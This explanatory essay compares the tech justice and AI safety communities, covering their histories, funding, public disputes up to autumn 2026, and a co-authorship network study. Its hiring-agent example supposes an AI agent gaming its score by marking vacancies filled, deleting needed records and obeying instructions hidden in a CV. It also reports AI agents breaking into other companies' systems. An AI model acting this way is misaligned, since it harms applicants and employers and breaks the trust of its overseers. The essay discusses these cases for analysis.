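# Tech justice and AI safety: whether they are separate camps and whether both can be right

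## The two communities and what they disagree about

Tech justice and AI safety are two movements of researchers and campaigners who warn about artificial intelligence (AI). Tech justice opposes injustice that technology causes or worsens, such as discrimination, surveillance, exploited labour and concentrated corporate power. AI safety aims to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control of AI systems. Tech justice advocates concentrate on present harms, the injuries that AI systems already in use cause to identifiable people or groups. AI safety researchers give much of their attention to catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes death or damage on a very large scale, and existential risk, the chance that it causes human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

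People with near-term worries and people with long-term worries have been at odds for at least ten years. In *Transcript*, a podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, Conn (2016) recalled watching four White House symposia that summer where researchers often insisted that discussion stay on short-term issues. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, define the present divide as a struggle over how to allocate attention, public awareness, preparedness and funding among competing concerns. On that definition, either side could accept that the other's worries are real and still disagree about how to divide scarce resources.

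### Tech justice and AI ethics

Tech justice has roots in civil rights work. In February 2014, during a 90-day White House review of "big data", a coalition that included the NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Urban League issued civil rights principles for the new technology. In the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014), the members called for an end to high-tech profiling and for closer scrutiny of computerised decisions about employment, health, education and credit. The organisers of a conference in Washington that October, in Data & Society's *Data & Civil Rights* (2014), added criminal justice, finance and housing to the fields affected by large-scale data analysis. Data & Society, a research institute, still works on these subjects. Ruha Benjamin, a professor of African American studies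 at Princeton, places the conversation within "a much longer freedom struggle", as Tech Policy Press reported in *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI*.

AI ethics is the academic field closest to tech justice, and it focuses on fairness, accountability and transparency. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace its ideas to critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, which examines how technical work and society shape each other. The field also has technical roots. According to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), awareness of bias in data-driven systems spread first among data mining researchers, who echoed older worries about bias in computer systems, and investigations by civil society groups then drew in many more people. The evidence came from studies of systems in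 use. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, cite unequal error rates in face analysis and a health care algorithm that referred too few Black patients.

The field's largest conference, ACM FAccT, takes its name from fairness, accountability and transparency and grew out of a series of workshops on machine learning. Its first full meeting, in New York in February 2018, had a programme of 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials, and the organisers expected more than 450 people. Google, Facebook Research and the MacArthur Foundation helped pay for it. The conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) began the same year.

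Some of the community's best-known organisations have since avoided corporate funding. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team until she was forced out in 2020, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) a year later with grants from four foundations. In DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), Gebru said that AI "needs to be brought back down to earth". The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, works on commercial surveillance, the concentration of power in very few companies and the lack of public accountability, and it takes no corporate donations. Other groups focus more on campaigning. Joy Buolamwini, an AI researcher and poet, launched the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016 to combine research with art and public advocacy. Fight for the Future organises mass campaigns on digital rights, and argues in *The Future is Ours* that technology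 policy falls hardest on communities of colour, people on low incomes, religious minorities and political dissidents.

### AI safety

AI safety grew out of the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* begins its history around 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list whose members wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman machine intelligence. Yudkowsky still wanted this in 1998, but by 2001 he was working on how to design a benevolent AI system, and he never found an answer that satisfied him. Bostrom went on to found the Future of Humanity Institute and write *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Roytburg and Miller, Bostrom holds that a superintelligent system could turn out either extremely well or catastrophically, so before one is built, researchers must work on alignment, which means making an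 AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. They describe Yudkowsky as expecting any superintelligence built with current methods to escape control and cause human extinction.

Money for AI safety came largely through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its early donors concentrated on extreme poverty. Many of its leading thinkers later took up longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future is a key moral priority now, which gives enormous weight to preventing extinction. The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was slow to take up the subject. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a sharp criticism of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, and Open Philanthropy made advanced AI a formal grant area only in 2016. Justen, who discloses working for an organization that Open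 Philanthropy also funds, puts its spending on AI risk since then at more than $530 million.

This community grew up mostly outside universities. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how its ideas spread through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted to AI safety alone, and much new work appears as preprints and blog posts. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

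A more conventional engineering strand took shape in 2016. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined an accident as harmful and unexpected behaviour from a system whose designer had a different objective in mind. Working at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, they set out five research problems that engineers could test on ordinary machine learning systems. They thought discussing superintelligence was unnecessary for this work and tended to become speculative. They also wrote that they "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy", so support for the other community's subject appears in one of the founding documents of technical AI safety.

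Much of this work now happens inside the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Seven senior staff left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they doubted that OpenAI's leaders took safety seriously enough. Several frontier companies publish frameworks that state which dangerous capabilities would require them to add safeguards. Silva and Oduro find that the frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and loss of control, and that most contain no trigger for racial or other discrimination. Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. Many safety researchers draw salaries from the firms whose power tech justice groups such as AI Now and DAIR exist to oppose.

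### Labels that overlap

None of these names has a fixed scope. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use "responsible AI" for all technical and social efforts to make AI safe, ethical and beneficial. "AI safety" can be just as broad. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider defining AI safety as all projects that aim to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This definition would include research on biased hiring software, but they find that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that people sometimes treat alignment as a third camp and sometimes as part of either ethics or safety.

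"Tech justice" and "AI ethics" also differ, since a mathematician may publish on definitions of fairness without joining any campaign, and Fight for the Future runs campaigns without being an academic body. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 experts for *Studying People to Study AI*, recruiting mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which people from both fields attend. They sorted the experts into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative research instead of two camps, so as not to exclude those who fit neither label. Any count of "safety" or "ethics" papers therefore depends on how the person counting defines those terms.

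Both communities have internal disagreements. The sharpest dispute in AI safety is over Anthropic. People near Open Philanthropy tend to see a cautious company that can test safeguards on frontier models and set standards for its rivals, while many near Yudkowsky see another firm racing to build the technology it warns about. A critic quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* complains that some in the community still sort AI companies into "good guys" and "bad guys" when all of them are in the same race. Ethics researchers have criticised their own field too. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a study of the conference's papers and culture, calls for more work on governance, stronger ties to real-world problems and a more inclusive community. Silva and Oduro, who strongly criticise AI safety, also say that ethics research has often misunderstood how technology affects people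 in practice.

### One hiring system under two examinations

The difference in approach is clearest when applied to a single system. For example, a company might let an AI agent, a program that can carry out a series of actions by itself, read job applications, rank the applicants, send rejections and book interviews. The Algorithmic Justice League lists hiring among the decisions in which AI can harm vulnerable and marginalised people.

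An AI ethics researcher would first look at who gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and the agent invites 300 men and 180 women. The selection rates are 30 and 18 per cent, so the agent fails a test of group fairness, which compares selection rates or error rates between groups. A test of individual fairness checks whether similar applicants get similar treatment. The researcher would then ask whether a rejected applicant can get an explanation and appeal, who labelled the training data and for what pay, and whether the company should automate the decision at all.

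An AI safety researcher would look for gaps between what the designers meant and what the agent does. The five problems that Amodei and colleagues described fit the case:

- *Reward hacking.* If the agent earns its score by closing vacancies, it may mark posts as filled when nobody has started work.
- *Negative side effects.* It may delete records that other departments need, because nothing in its objective gives them value.
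- *Scalable oversight.* Staff may have time to check only one decision in 200.
- *Safe exploration.* The agent may try out an untested screening rule on real applicants.
- *Distributional shift.* An agent trained on office jobs may misjudge applications for warehouse work, and do so silently.

The safety researcher would also check whether an applicant could hide instructions to the agent in a CV, whether the agent can access payroll or email accounts it doesn't need, and whether staff can stop the agent.

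A system can pass a safety test and fail a fairness test, or the reverse. If an employer wants recruits who resemble its current staff, a hiring agent that delivers them is aligned with its user's goal but still discriminates. An agent that selects candidates from different groups at equal rates may still obey an instruction hidden in a CV. Roytburg and Miller contrast a problem of control with a problem of justice: safety researchers ask how to hold a system to an objective, while ethics researchers ask whose interests the objective represents.

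*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) applies the second approach to a real death. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. In AI safety terms this resembles absent supervision, and the obvious remedy is an oversight mechanism. Uber already had one, but managers rarely used it to review operators' behaviour, and federal investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety research focuses too much on the developer's control over the machine and too little on the organisation around it. Their criticism aims to prevent the same kind of accident, so it is hard to assign to either camp.

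### Distinctness, competition and validity

People tend to conflate three questions in this dispute: whether tech justice and AI safety are distinct groups, whether they compete for attention and money, and whether both sets of concerns can be valid. The answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others. For example, two groups with no members in common could lobby for the same law, and a researcher who holds both concerns still has to choose which grant application to write.

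Whether the two communities are separate depends on who works with whom, who funds them, where they publish and what they study, so co-authorship records and the contents of papers are the best evidence. Public quarrels show that prominent people regard each other as opponents, but are a poor guide to what the less prominent majority think.

People who say the two communities compete usually make the distraction argument, that concern about extinction takes attention, money or political will from present harms. Supporting it requires evidence that present harms would otherwise have received more news coverage, grants or legislators' time. A falling share of funding is not enough. If total funding rises from $10 million to $30 million while the share for ethics research drops from a half to a third, ethics researchers have $10 million where they had $5 million. Experiments can test whether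 reading about extinction makes people care less about discrimination, but they cannot show what a foundation or a parliament does. A related suspicion is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. Justen reports this suspicion among opponents of regulation, who accuse established firms of using safety talk against smaller rivals. Lobbying records and the conduct of campaigns can help in assessing that accusation.

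A concern is valid if the harm is real, or likely enough that a reasonable person should not dismiss it. Its priority depends on how it compares with other concerns, so a valid concern can rank below another. Suppose a town has lead in its water pipes and a dam upstream with a one per cent chance of failing each year. If the budget covers only one repair, the council has to compare how many people each danger would hurt, how likely that harm is, and what each repair would cost. It may choose to repair the dam even though the lead is also harmful.

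Statements about AI often rank harms in this way but sound as if they deny the lesser harm. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whom Silva and Oduro quote, called the prospect of machines replacing humans as the leading intelligence "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Taken literally, this implies that bias is also a threat. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that once everyone is extinct other issues "cease to even matter". That is true, but it doesn't show how likely extinction is or whether anyone can prevent it. Silva and Oduro dispute the ranking itself. They argue that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it, and that anti-Black racism is one. A complaint in the opposite direction, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that engineers cannot easily turn demands for justice into changes to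 a model. If this is correct, some ethics research can be expected to achieve less, but the injustice is no less real.

Incident records and audits can establish that present harms occur. Nobody can collect cases of human extinction, so the case for worrying about it rests on experiments with current models, smaller failures that resemble the feared one, and arguments about what more capable systems would do. Deciding which concern should take priority requires all of this evidence and argument, plus a value judgement about how to weigh definite harm to some people now against a small chance of death for everyone, including people not yet born.

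## What members of each community say about the other

Most people who know of the divide learned about it from open letters, opinion columns and interviews in which a fairly small number of prominent people describe one another. The dispute became much more heated between 2020 and 2023, as language models improved and reached the public, and it flared up again in the autumn of 2026.

### Stochastic parrots and effective altruism, 2020 to 2022

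In late 2020 Gebru, then still at Google, was working on a paper about large language models, which power modern chatbots and learn to predict text from enormous collections of it. Her co-authors included Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team with her. Google wanted them to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. Google then said that Gebru had resigned, but she says that it fired her, and Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) gives the paper as the reason. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, came out at the FAccT conference in March 2021 and listed Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

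"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned about the financial and environmental costs of ever larger language models and about their tendency to promote racism. The title calls these models parrots because, on the paper's account, they string words together according to probabilities learned from their training data, without any reference to meaning. This account has mattered as much to the quarrel as the list of harms, because anyone who accepts it has little reason to fear that a language model will form plans of its own. The paper still warned that applications built to mimic people convincingly "bring risk of extreme harms".

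By 2022 journalists were writing about two hostile groups. *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022), a Vox article, contrasted teams working on privacy and bias with teams working on alignment, which fewer AI labs had. It also quoted someone on the safety side, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former policy director of OpenAI, who wrote that many people who work on long-term AI policy ignore or play down the harm AI is already doing. Clark gave no figures, but his claim deserves more trust than the same criticism from an outsider would, because he was describing colleagues he knew.

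Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, had just begun a year's leave from the University of Texas to work on safety at OpenAI when he gave a talk at the university in November 2022. He said he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". He compared them to the rival liberation fronts in Monty Python, which want the same thing. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls the quip overly pointed but finds more truth in it than one might wish. Aaronson's impression was second-hand, and he worked with only one of the two communities.

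At the end of that month, Gebru criticized the safety community's funders in a WIRED essay, "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". It appeared weeks after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. Gebru argued that rich people who said they feared superhuman AI had funded the companies racing to build it. This criticism is about money and conduct, so it could be correct even if the danger were real. Many safety researchers close to Yudkowsky make a similar complaint about Anthropic.

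### The pause letter and the reply, 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to "pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). The letter said that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Its questions included whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs, which many ethics researchers also worry about. Another was whether people should create nonhuman minds that might eventually replace them.

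Elon Musk signed the call for a pause, but Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) pointed out that the leaders of the biggest companies selling the technology, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, did not. Critics would still later accuse those leaders of using such warnings for their own ends.

To support its case, the letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*, whose authors objected within days. Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". She thought the letter promoted a story about AI that benefited the institute's supporters, including the Musk Foundation, a major donor. She added that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Bender welcomed the letter's question about propaganda but called the questions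 after it "unhinged".

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied to the letter on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that the harms "are real and present and follow from the acts of people and corporations", and they wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real, but thought talk of powerful digital minds overshadowed these proposals.

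Both documents asked governments to regulate AI companies, so they were closer on policy than their tone suggests. Gebru and her co-authors objected more deeply to the letter's account of where the danger comes from. The letter's writers worried about what a more capable machine might do, while Gebru and her co-authors worried about what companies were choosing to do with the machines they already had. A pause on training bigger models would have left all of those machines in use.

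Semafor quoted two other critics, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote that the letter "distracts from the real issues and makes it harder to address them". Semafor's two reporters disagreed. One accepted that every other concern would become secondary if machines were about to overtake people, but saw no specific evidence that they were. The other wrote that a large share of the people making the most extreme arguments belonged to effective altruism, while the working conditions of data labellers and the spread of deepfake pornography got relatively little attention. The journalist Casey Newton didn't know whether the alarmists were right, but he thought that harm was more likely if the industry kept moving at full speed.

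A second open letter, one sentence long, followed that spring, and this time the heads of the major AI companies signed. The responses were harsher. Häggström quotes Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, who dismissed existential risk as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". He also cites a *Nature* editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". These critics wanted the discussion of existential risk to end, rather than a fairer share of attention for their own concerns.

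### Whether the two were ever one field

Journalists had begun to call the dispute a schism, and in July 2023 Bender published an essay objecting to the word. She argues in the opening passage, reprinted by the technology news site OODA Loop, that a schism can only happen to something that was once whole, and that AI ethics and AI safety never were. She also rejects the idea that they are two sides of a debate. As she describes them, the AI safety group makes a lot of noise about fears inspired by "fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs'", while the AI ethics group studies harms that are really happening.

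The history supports Bender's view, since tech justice grew out of civil rights work and AI safety largely out of the Extropians' mailing list. Bristow and colleagues agree that the two communities come from different disciplines and cultures, and add that in many cases they have never had substantial contact. The term "AI safety" has also changed meaning. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, it used to refer to practical problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. The nearest thing to a common starting point is the passage in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that endorses work on fairness and privacy, but that endorsement doesn't make the two communities one field.

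But this does not show how separate the groups are now, since people who start in different places can come to share methods, employers and conferences. Bender's second claim, that one side studies real harms and the other a fantasy, is a judgement about the evidence for existential risk, so the history of the two fields cannot settle it.

Bristow and colleagues also reject the picture of two camps, but they do so because they think the groups overlap too much for anyone to sort people into one or the other, whereas Bender thinks the word "schism" makes the groups sound closer than they ever were. Their paper first sets out a stereotype of each group, drawn from the press, blogs and social media, and capitalizes the names to mark them as stereotypes. In these stereotypes, "Ethics" people care about bias, inequality and mistreated workers, see the root of the problem as social, and think the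 excitement about recent AI is unjustified, while "Alignment" people care about extinction, see the problem as technical, and think the excitement is justified.

They then list what each group holds against the other. Ethics researchers say that people in AI safety:

- attach probabilities to catastrophes without evidence
- come mostly from a narrow set of elite, wealthy and male backgrounds
- draw money and talent away from existing harms
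- rely on a corrupt ideology, which some critics call TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism.

Safety researchers reply that the TESCREAL label lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. They complain that ethics researchers dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI without a sound argument and use insults instead of reasons. Bristow and colleagues collected some of the insults: fixation, fearmongering, pseudo-religion, and "spicy autocorrect" for the language models themselves. Each community complains that the other dismisses its concerns without engaging with them.

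Bristow and colleagues argue that the stereotypes fail because many people hold combinations of views that fit neither. Someone can think that AI will soon do most paid work, that the companies building it have too much power, and that openly released models are harmless. The political left and right are each divided over whether to take uncontrollable AI seriously. Both communities also distrust technology companies and support many of the same policies. In the published abstract, Bristow and colleagues describe the two as "overlapping communities" with a good deal of goodwill between them.

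Bristow and colleagues do accept that one difference is real. Safety researchers generally expect that developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while ethics researchers think this is very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. Much of the bad feeling follows from that disagreement. If a danger seems absurd to you, a clever person who keeps warning about it looks foolish or dishonest. Bristow and colleagues list the presumption of good faith among the things that depend on this disagreement.

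Their account has limits as evidence. They withheld seven of their references because the subject is sensitive, so readers cannot check the examples that rest on those. For the same reason, they did not name the people who commented on drafts. They also wrote the paper to calm the dispute, and it ends with proposals for doing so. They believe that only a minority opposes building bridges, but they did not run a survey.

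### The exchange of autumn 2026

The dispute returned to the news in September 2026, when Altman, Amodei and Musk called for AI development to slow down. On 11 September WIRED published an interview with Gebru. The headline attributed to her a claim about intent, that all the doom talk is "meant to distract us".

Three days later, Natasha Lennard (2026) made a more careful version of the charge in the Intercept, in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Lennard leaves open whether the executives really believe that AI might kill everyone or are trying to attract investment, but argues that either way, warnings about extinction are "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the damage that AI is known to be doing already. Lennard finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data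 centres and AI in classrooms.

An argument from convenience avoids guessing at anyone's state of mind, but it proves less, because many true statements are convenient for the people who make them. The executives may also have spoken up when they did because they were frightened, not because they wanted to change the subject. In the months before, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into other companies' computer systems, according to Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026). Lennard also concedes that AI shares had fallen during the latest round of warnings, which doesn't fit well with the theory that the warnings were meant to bring in investors.

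On 17 September 2026, Bender published *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, a reading list for anxious readers, with the sociologist Alex Hanna and the journalist Decca Muldowney. They describe a subculture in the industry that "fervently believes they are building a machine god", and regret that policymakers "who should know better" have accepted what is ultimately Big Tech's own story. They call their method "ridicule as praxis", and one of the podcast episodes they recommend mocks Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel with Max Tegmark on the existential threat of AI. The list also includes Gebru's 2022 essay on effective altruism, so they were still recommending the case against AI safety's funders after four years of change in the technology.

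The newsletter also quotes *The AI Con*, by Bender and Hanna, on why they group "doomers" with "boosters", the people who expect AI to bring prosperity. They argue that both groups believe AI's development is inevitable, that the result will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will benefit everyone if people handle it well. This fairly describes many company executives, but it fits Yudkowsky badly, since he expects extinction and wants nobody to build such AI. The book calls the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin, or even nonexistent. By September 2026 that was too strong, because agents had broken into real companies' systems. Those break-ins are a long way from extinction, but they are small-scale examples of machines doing harmful things that their developers did not intend. The newsletter recommends an article disputing that OpenAI's models "escaped containment", so it took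 the incidents into account but rejected the usual description of them.

Malo Bourgon, who belongs to the part of the safety community that trusts the companies least, has replied to the charge of bad faith. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. On 24 September, the day after Altman and Amodei addressed the United Nations Security Council, he told Democracy Now! that there was "a bunch of reason to be cynical" about the chief executives, but he thought they sincerely feared losing control of the technology. Bourgon wants governments to act on that fear, so he has an interest in other people finding it credible, though he has little reason to flatter companies whose work his institute regards as a threat to human life.

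Gebru appeared on the same programme a week later, as the winner of a 2026 Right Livelihood Award. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that Musk, Altman and Amodei market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing how faulty and unreliable they are. She believes that they are lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that courts won't hold them liable under existing law, and she calls this regulatory capture. Two days before the interview, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies had signed a set of voluntary safety standards (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). A voluntary agreement suits companies that would rather police themselves, but an interview can't establish whether they talk about extinction in order to get such agreements.

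She set out the theory at greater length in November, in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, a podcast episode hosted by the journalist Gil Duran (2026). She said that in 2015 she had asked Musk why he worried about AI when climate change was the real existential risk, and he answered that AI could kill every human but climate change would not. Gebru thinks such warnings contain a coded message that there will be a utopia if "the good guys" control the machine and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She said that OpenAI and Anthropic had been amplifying this message because they were about to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts. She added that they were now using it as an excuse *not* to sell shares. If selling shares and declining to sell them both count as signs of self-interest, it is hard to see what the companies could do that would count against the theory.

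The critics disagree about motive. Gebru describes a marketing strategy, while Bender and colleagues describe fervent believers. Goodman (2026), in *Regulation Should Target AI's Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*, reported in October that the technology journalist Paris Marx called superintelligence talk "a mix of science fiction and delusion", which also implies sincere belief. Lennard sets the question of motive aside, and Bristow and colleagues had already shown in 2024 why that is possible: talk of existential risk makes a company's product sound powerful, helps it recruit, and draws attention away from disputes over copyright and surveillance, whether or not the risk is real.

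In the middle of this exchange, on 26 September, NPR published a guide to the participants, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), which describes a range of competing voices and ideologies and denies that there are two opposing sides. Its lead picture shows Gebru, Amodei and Hinton alongside the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li, the White House adviser David Sacks and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Guides from 2023 had also counted more than two groups. Semafor found five kinds of criticism of AI, sorted by the harm people feared. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* divides the field into doomsayers, reformers and "warriors", who talk about national security and competition with China, and mostly agrees with the reformers. The totals differ because the writers sorted people differently. A reader who follows only Gebru and Bourgon would miss the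 people who want AI developed faster, who have often had more influence on governments than either of them.

### Who speaks most, and against whom

Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, expected the two communities to accuse each other about equally. He found instead that calls for the other side to step back "come overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp". From the safety side, he found little more than a snide remark by Yudkowsky and a statement by Hinton that being replaced by machines is a more serious threat than discrimination. The safety researchers he talks to almost never object to ethics researchers' work, but they are annoyed at being told to stop talking about extinction.

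In the autumn of 2026, Gebru, Lennard, Marx and the newsletter all attacked warnings about existential risk, while Bourgon defended the warnings without criticizing research on discrimination. But much of this criticism appeared on Democracy Now!, in Truthout and in the Intercept, left-wing outlets that are likely to give critics of technology companies more room.

Counting demands for silence also misses other forms of contempt. Clark said many long-term policy specialists ignore people instead of arguing with them, which leaves nothing to quote. Bristow and colleagues mention safety advocates who called the ethics researchers' concerns "pet issues" or a fight over status, and others who gloated about the press coverage their own ideas were getting. Some ethics researchers lost jobs or standing for raising their concerns, often at companies that later invested in safety. Häggström himself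 argues that ethics researchers so rarely offer good arguments against existential risk that one should look for psychological reasons why they dismiss it. Ethics researchers probably find that at least as unfriendly as safety advocates find being called doomers.

Money may explain part of the imbalance. AI safety has had a very large donor for a decade and has a place inside the leading companies, so its members have less reason to ask others to include them. Some of them dispute that their side is richer. If it is, though, ethics researchers would probably make most of the open complaints even if the dislike were mutual.

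The record also depends heavily on a few people. Gebru, Bender or both wrote or co-wrote the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, the WIRED essay, the reply to the pause letter, the essay on "schism" and the September 2026 newsletter, and Gebru gave three of that autumn's interviews. Their views have been consistent for more than five years and they know AI ethics from the inside, but they don't necessarily represent the field. Most of the hundreds of people who attend a conference like FAccT have never published an opinion about Yudkowsky. On the safety side, Yudkowsky is just as unrepresentative. In the week of the pause letter, he wrote in *TIME* that governments might have to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike", a proposal few of the letter's signatories would have endorsed.

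Bristow and colleagues think that newspapers and social media overstate the conflict. This is plausible because a journalist writing about a feud will call the people known for it, not a fairness researcher who has spent a year writing a paper with someone from a safety team.

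## Who writes papers with whom

Writing a paper together takes months of shared work and leaves a public record. In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller posted the first large-scale count of who writes with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. It appeared in July 2026 in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They conclude that the divide is a "structural reality". Their figures do show that researchers sort themselves by subject, though less sharply than the headline number suggests.

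### How papers and authors got their labels

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning in general, and five cover natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The other three are FAccT and AIES, the two main ethics conferences, and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning.

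They drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 for ethics, such as "racial bias" and "predictive policing", and kept every paper that matched at least one. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords matched 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers. But the false positive rates were 41 and 56 per cent, so they then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge from the titles and abstracts of the 11,831 remaining papers whether safety or ethics was the main topic of each. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

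Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the number of all keywords it matched. A paper with three safety matches and one ethics match scores 0.75. They call a paper "pure" safety if it scores 1, "pure" ethics if it scores 0, and mixed if it scores in between. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

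These labels cover more people than the two communities that argue in public. The safety list includes "explainability" and "out-of-distribution", which many engineers write about without any interest in existential risk. The ethics list includes "hate speech" and "copyright". A third of the papers come from the language conferences, where someone who builds a hate speech detector counts as an ethics researcher even if they have never been to FAccT. About one paper in five comes from FAccT or AIES.

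The study also leaves out many members of the two communities. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, where much safety research appears, partly because they have not been peer reviewed. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,780 safety papers for their own study, they had to get 1,397 of them from the output of 35 laboratories and various individuals. Tech justice campaigners rarely write conference papers.

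### Links within and between the groups

A co-authorship network links any two authors who have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller dropped everyone with only one paper in the collection, which left 4,564 authors. They found that 83.1 per cent of the links joined two authors on the same side, a share known as the network's *homophily*.

Some links would join people on the same side even if they chose co-authors at random. The 4,564 authors include 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors. If these 2,236 people paired off at random, about 30 per cent of pairs would be two safety authors and 20 per cent two ethics authors. That would give a homophily of about 50 per cent, compared with the observed 83.1 per cent.

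Statisticians call a baseline of this kind a *null model*, an artificial version of the data that leaves out the effect they are testing for but keeps other features the same. Roytburg and Miller used two. In one, they kept every link and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of co-authors and redrew the links at random. They ran each model 1,000 times and almost never found homophily as high as in the real data.

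They also give a figure for each group: 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors. An overall figure normally falls between the figures for its parts, but both of these can be lower if every author is on one of two sides, because links between the groups count once in the overall total and appear in both group totals. Out of 100 links, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 cross between the groups. Overall, 83 of the 100 stay within a group. The safety figure is 47 out of the 64 links that involve a safety author, and the ethics figure is 36 out of the 53 that involve an ethics author.

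The figures must include mixed authors, although Roytburg and Miller describe the links as joining authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". A pure safety author's papers match no ethics keywords, and a pure ethics author's papers match no safety keywords. A paper they wrote together would therefore match no keywords at all, and every paper in the collection matches at least one. If only pure authors counted, homophily would be 100 per cent by definition. Each of the 17 crossing links must therefore involve at least one mixed author whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to a side. They don't explain how they did this, though the obvious rule would be to count anyone who scores above 0.5 as a safety author.

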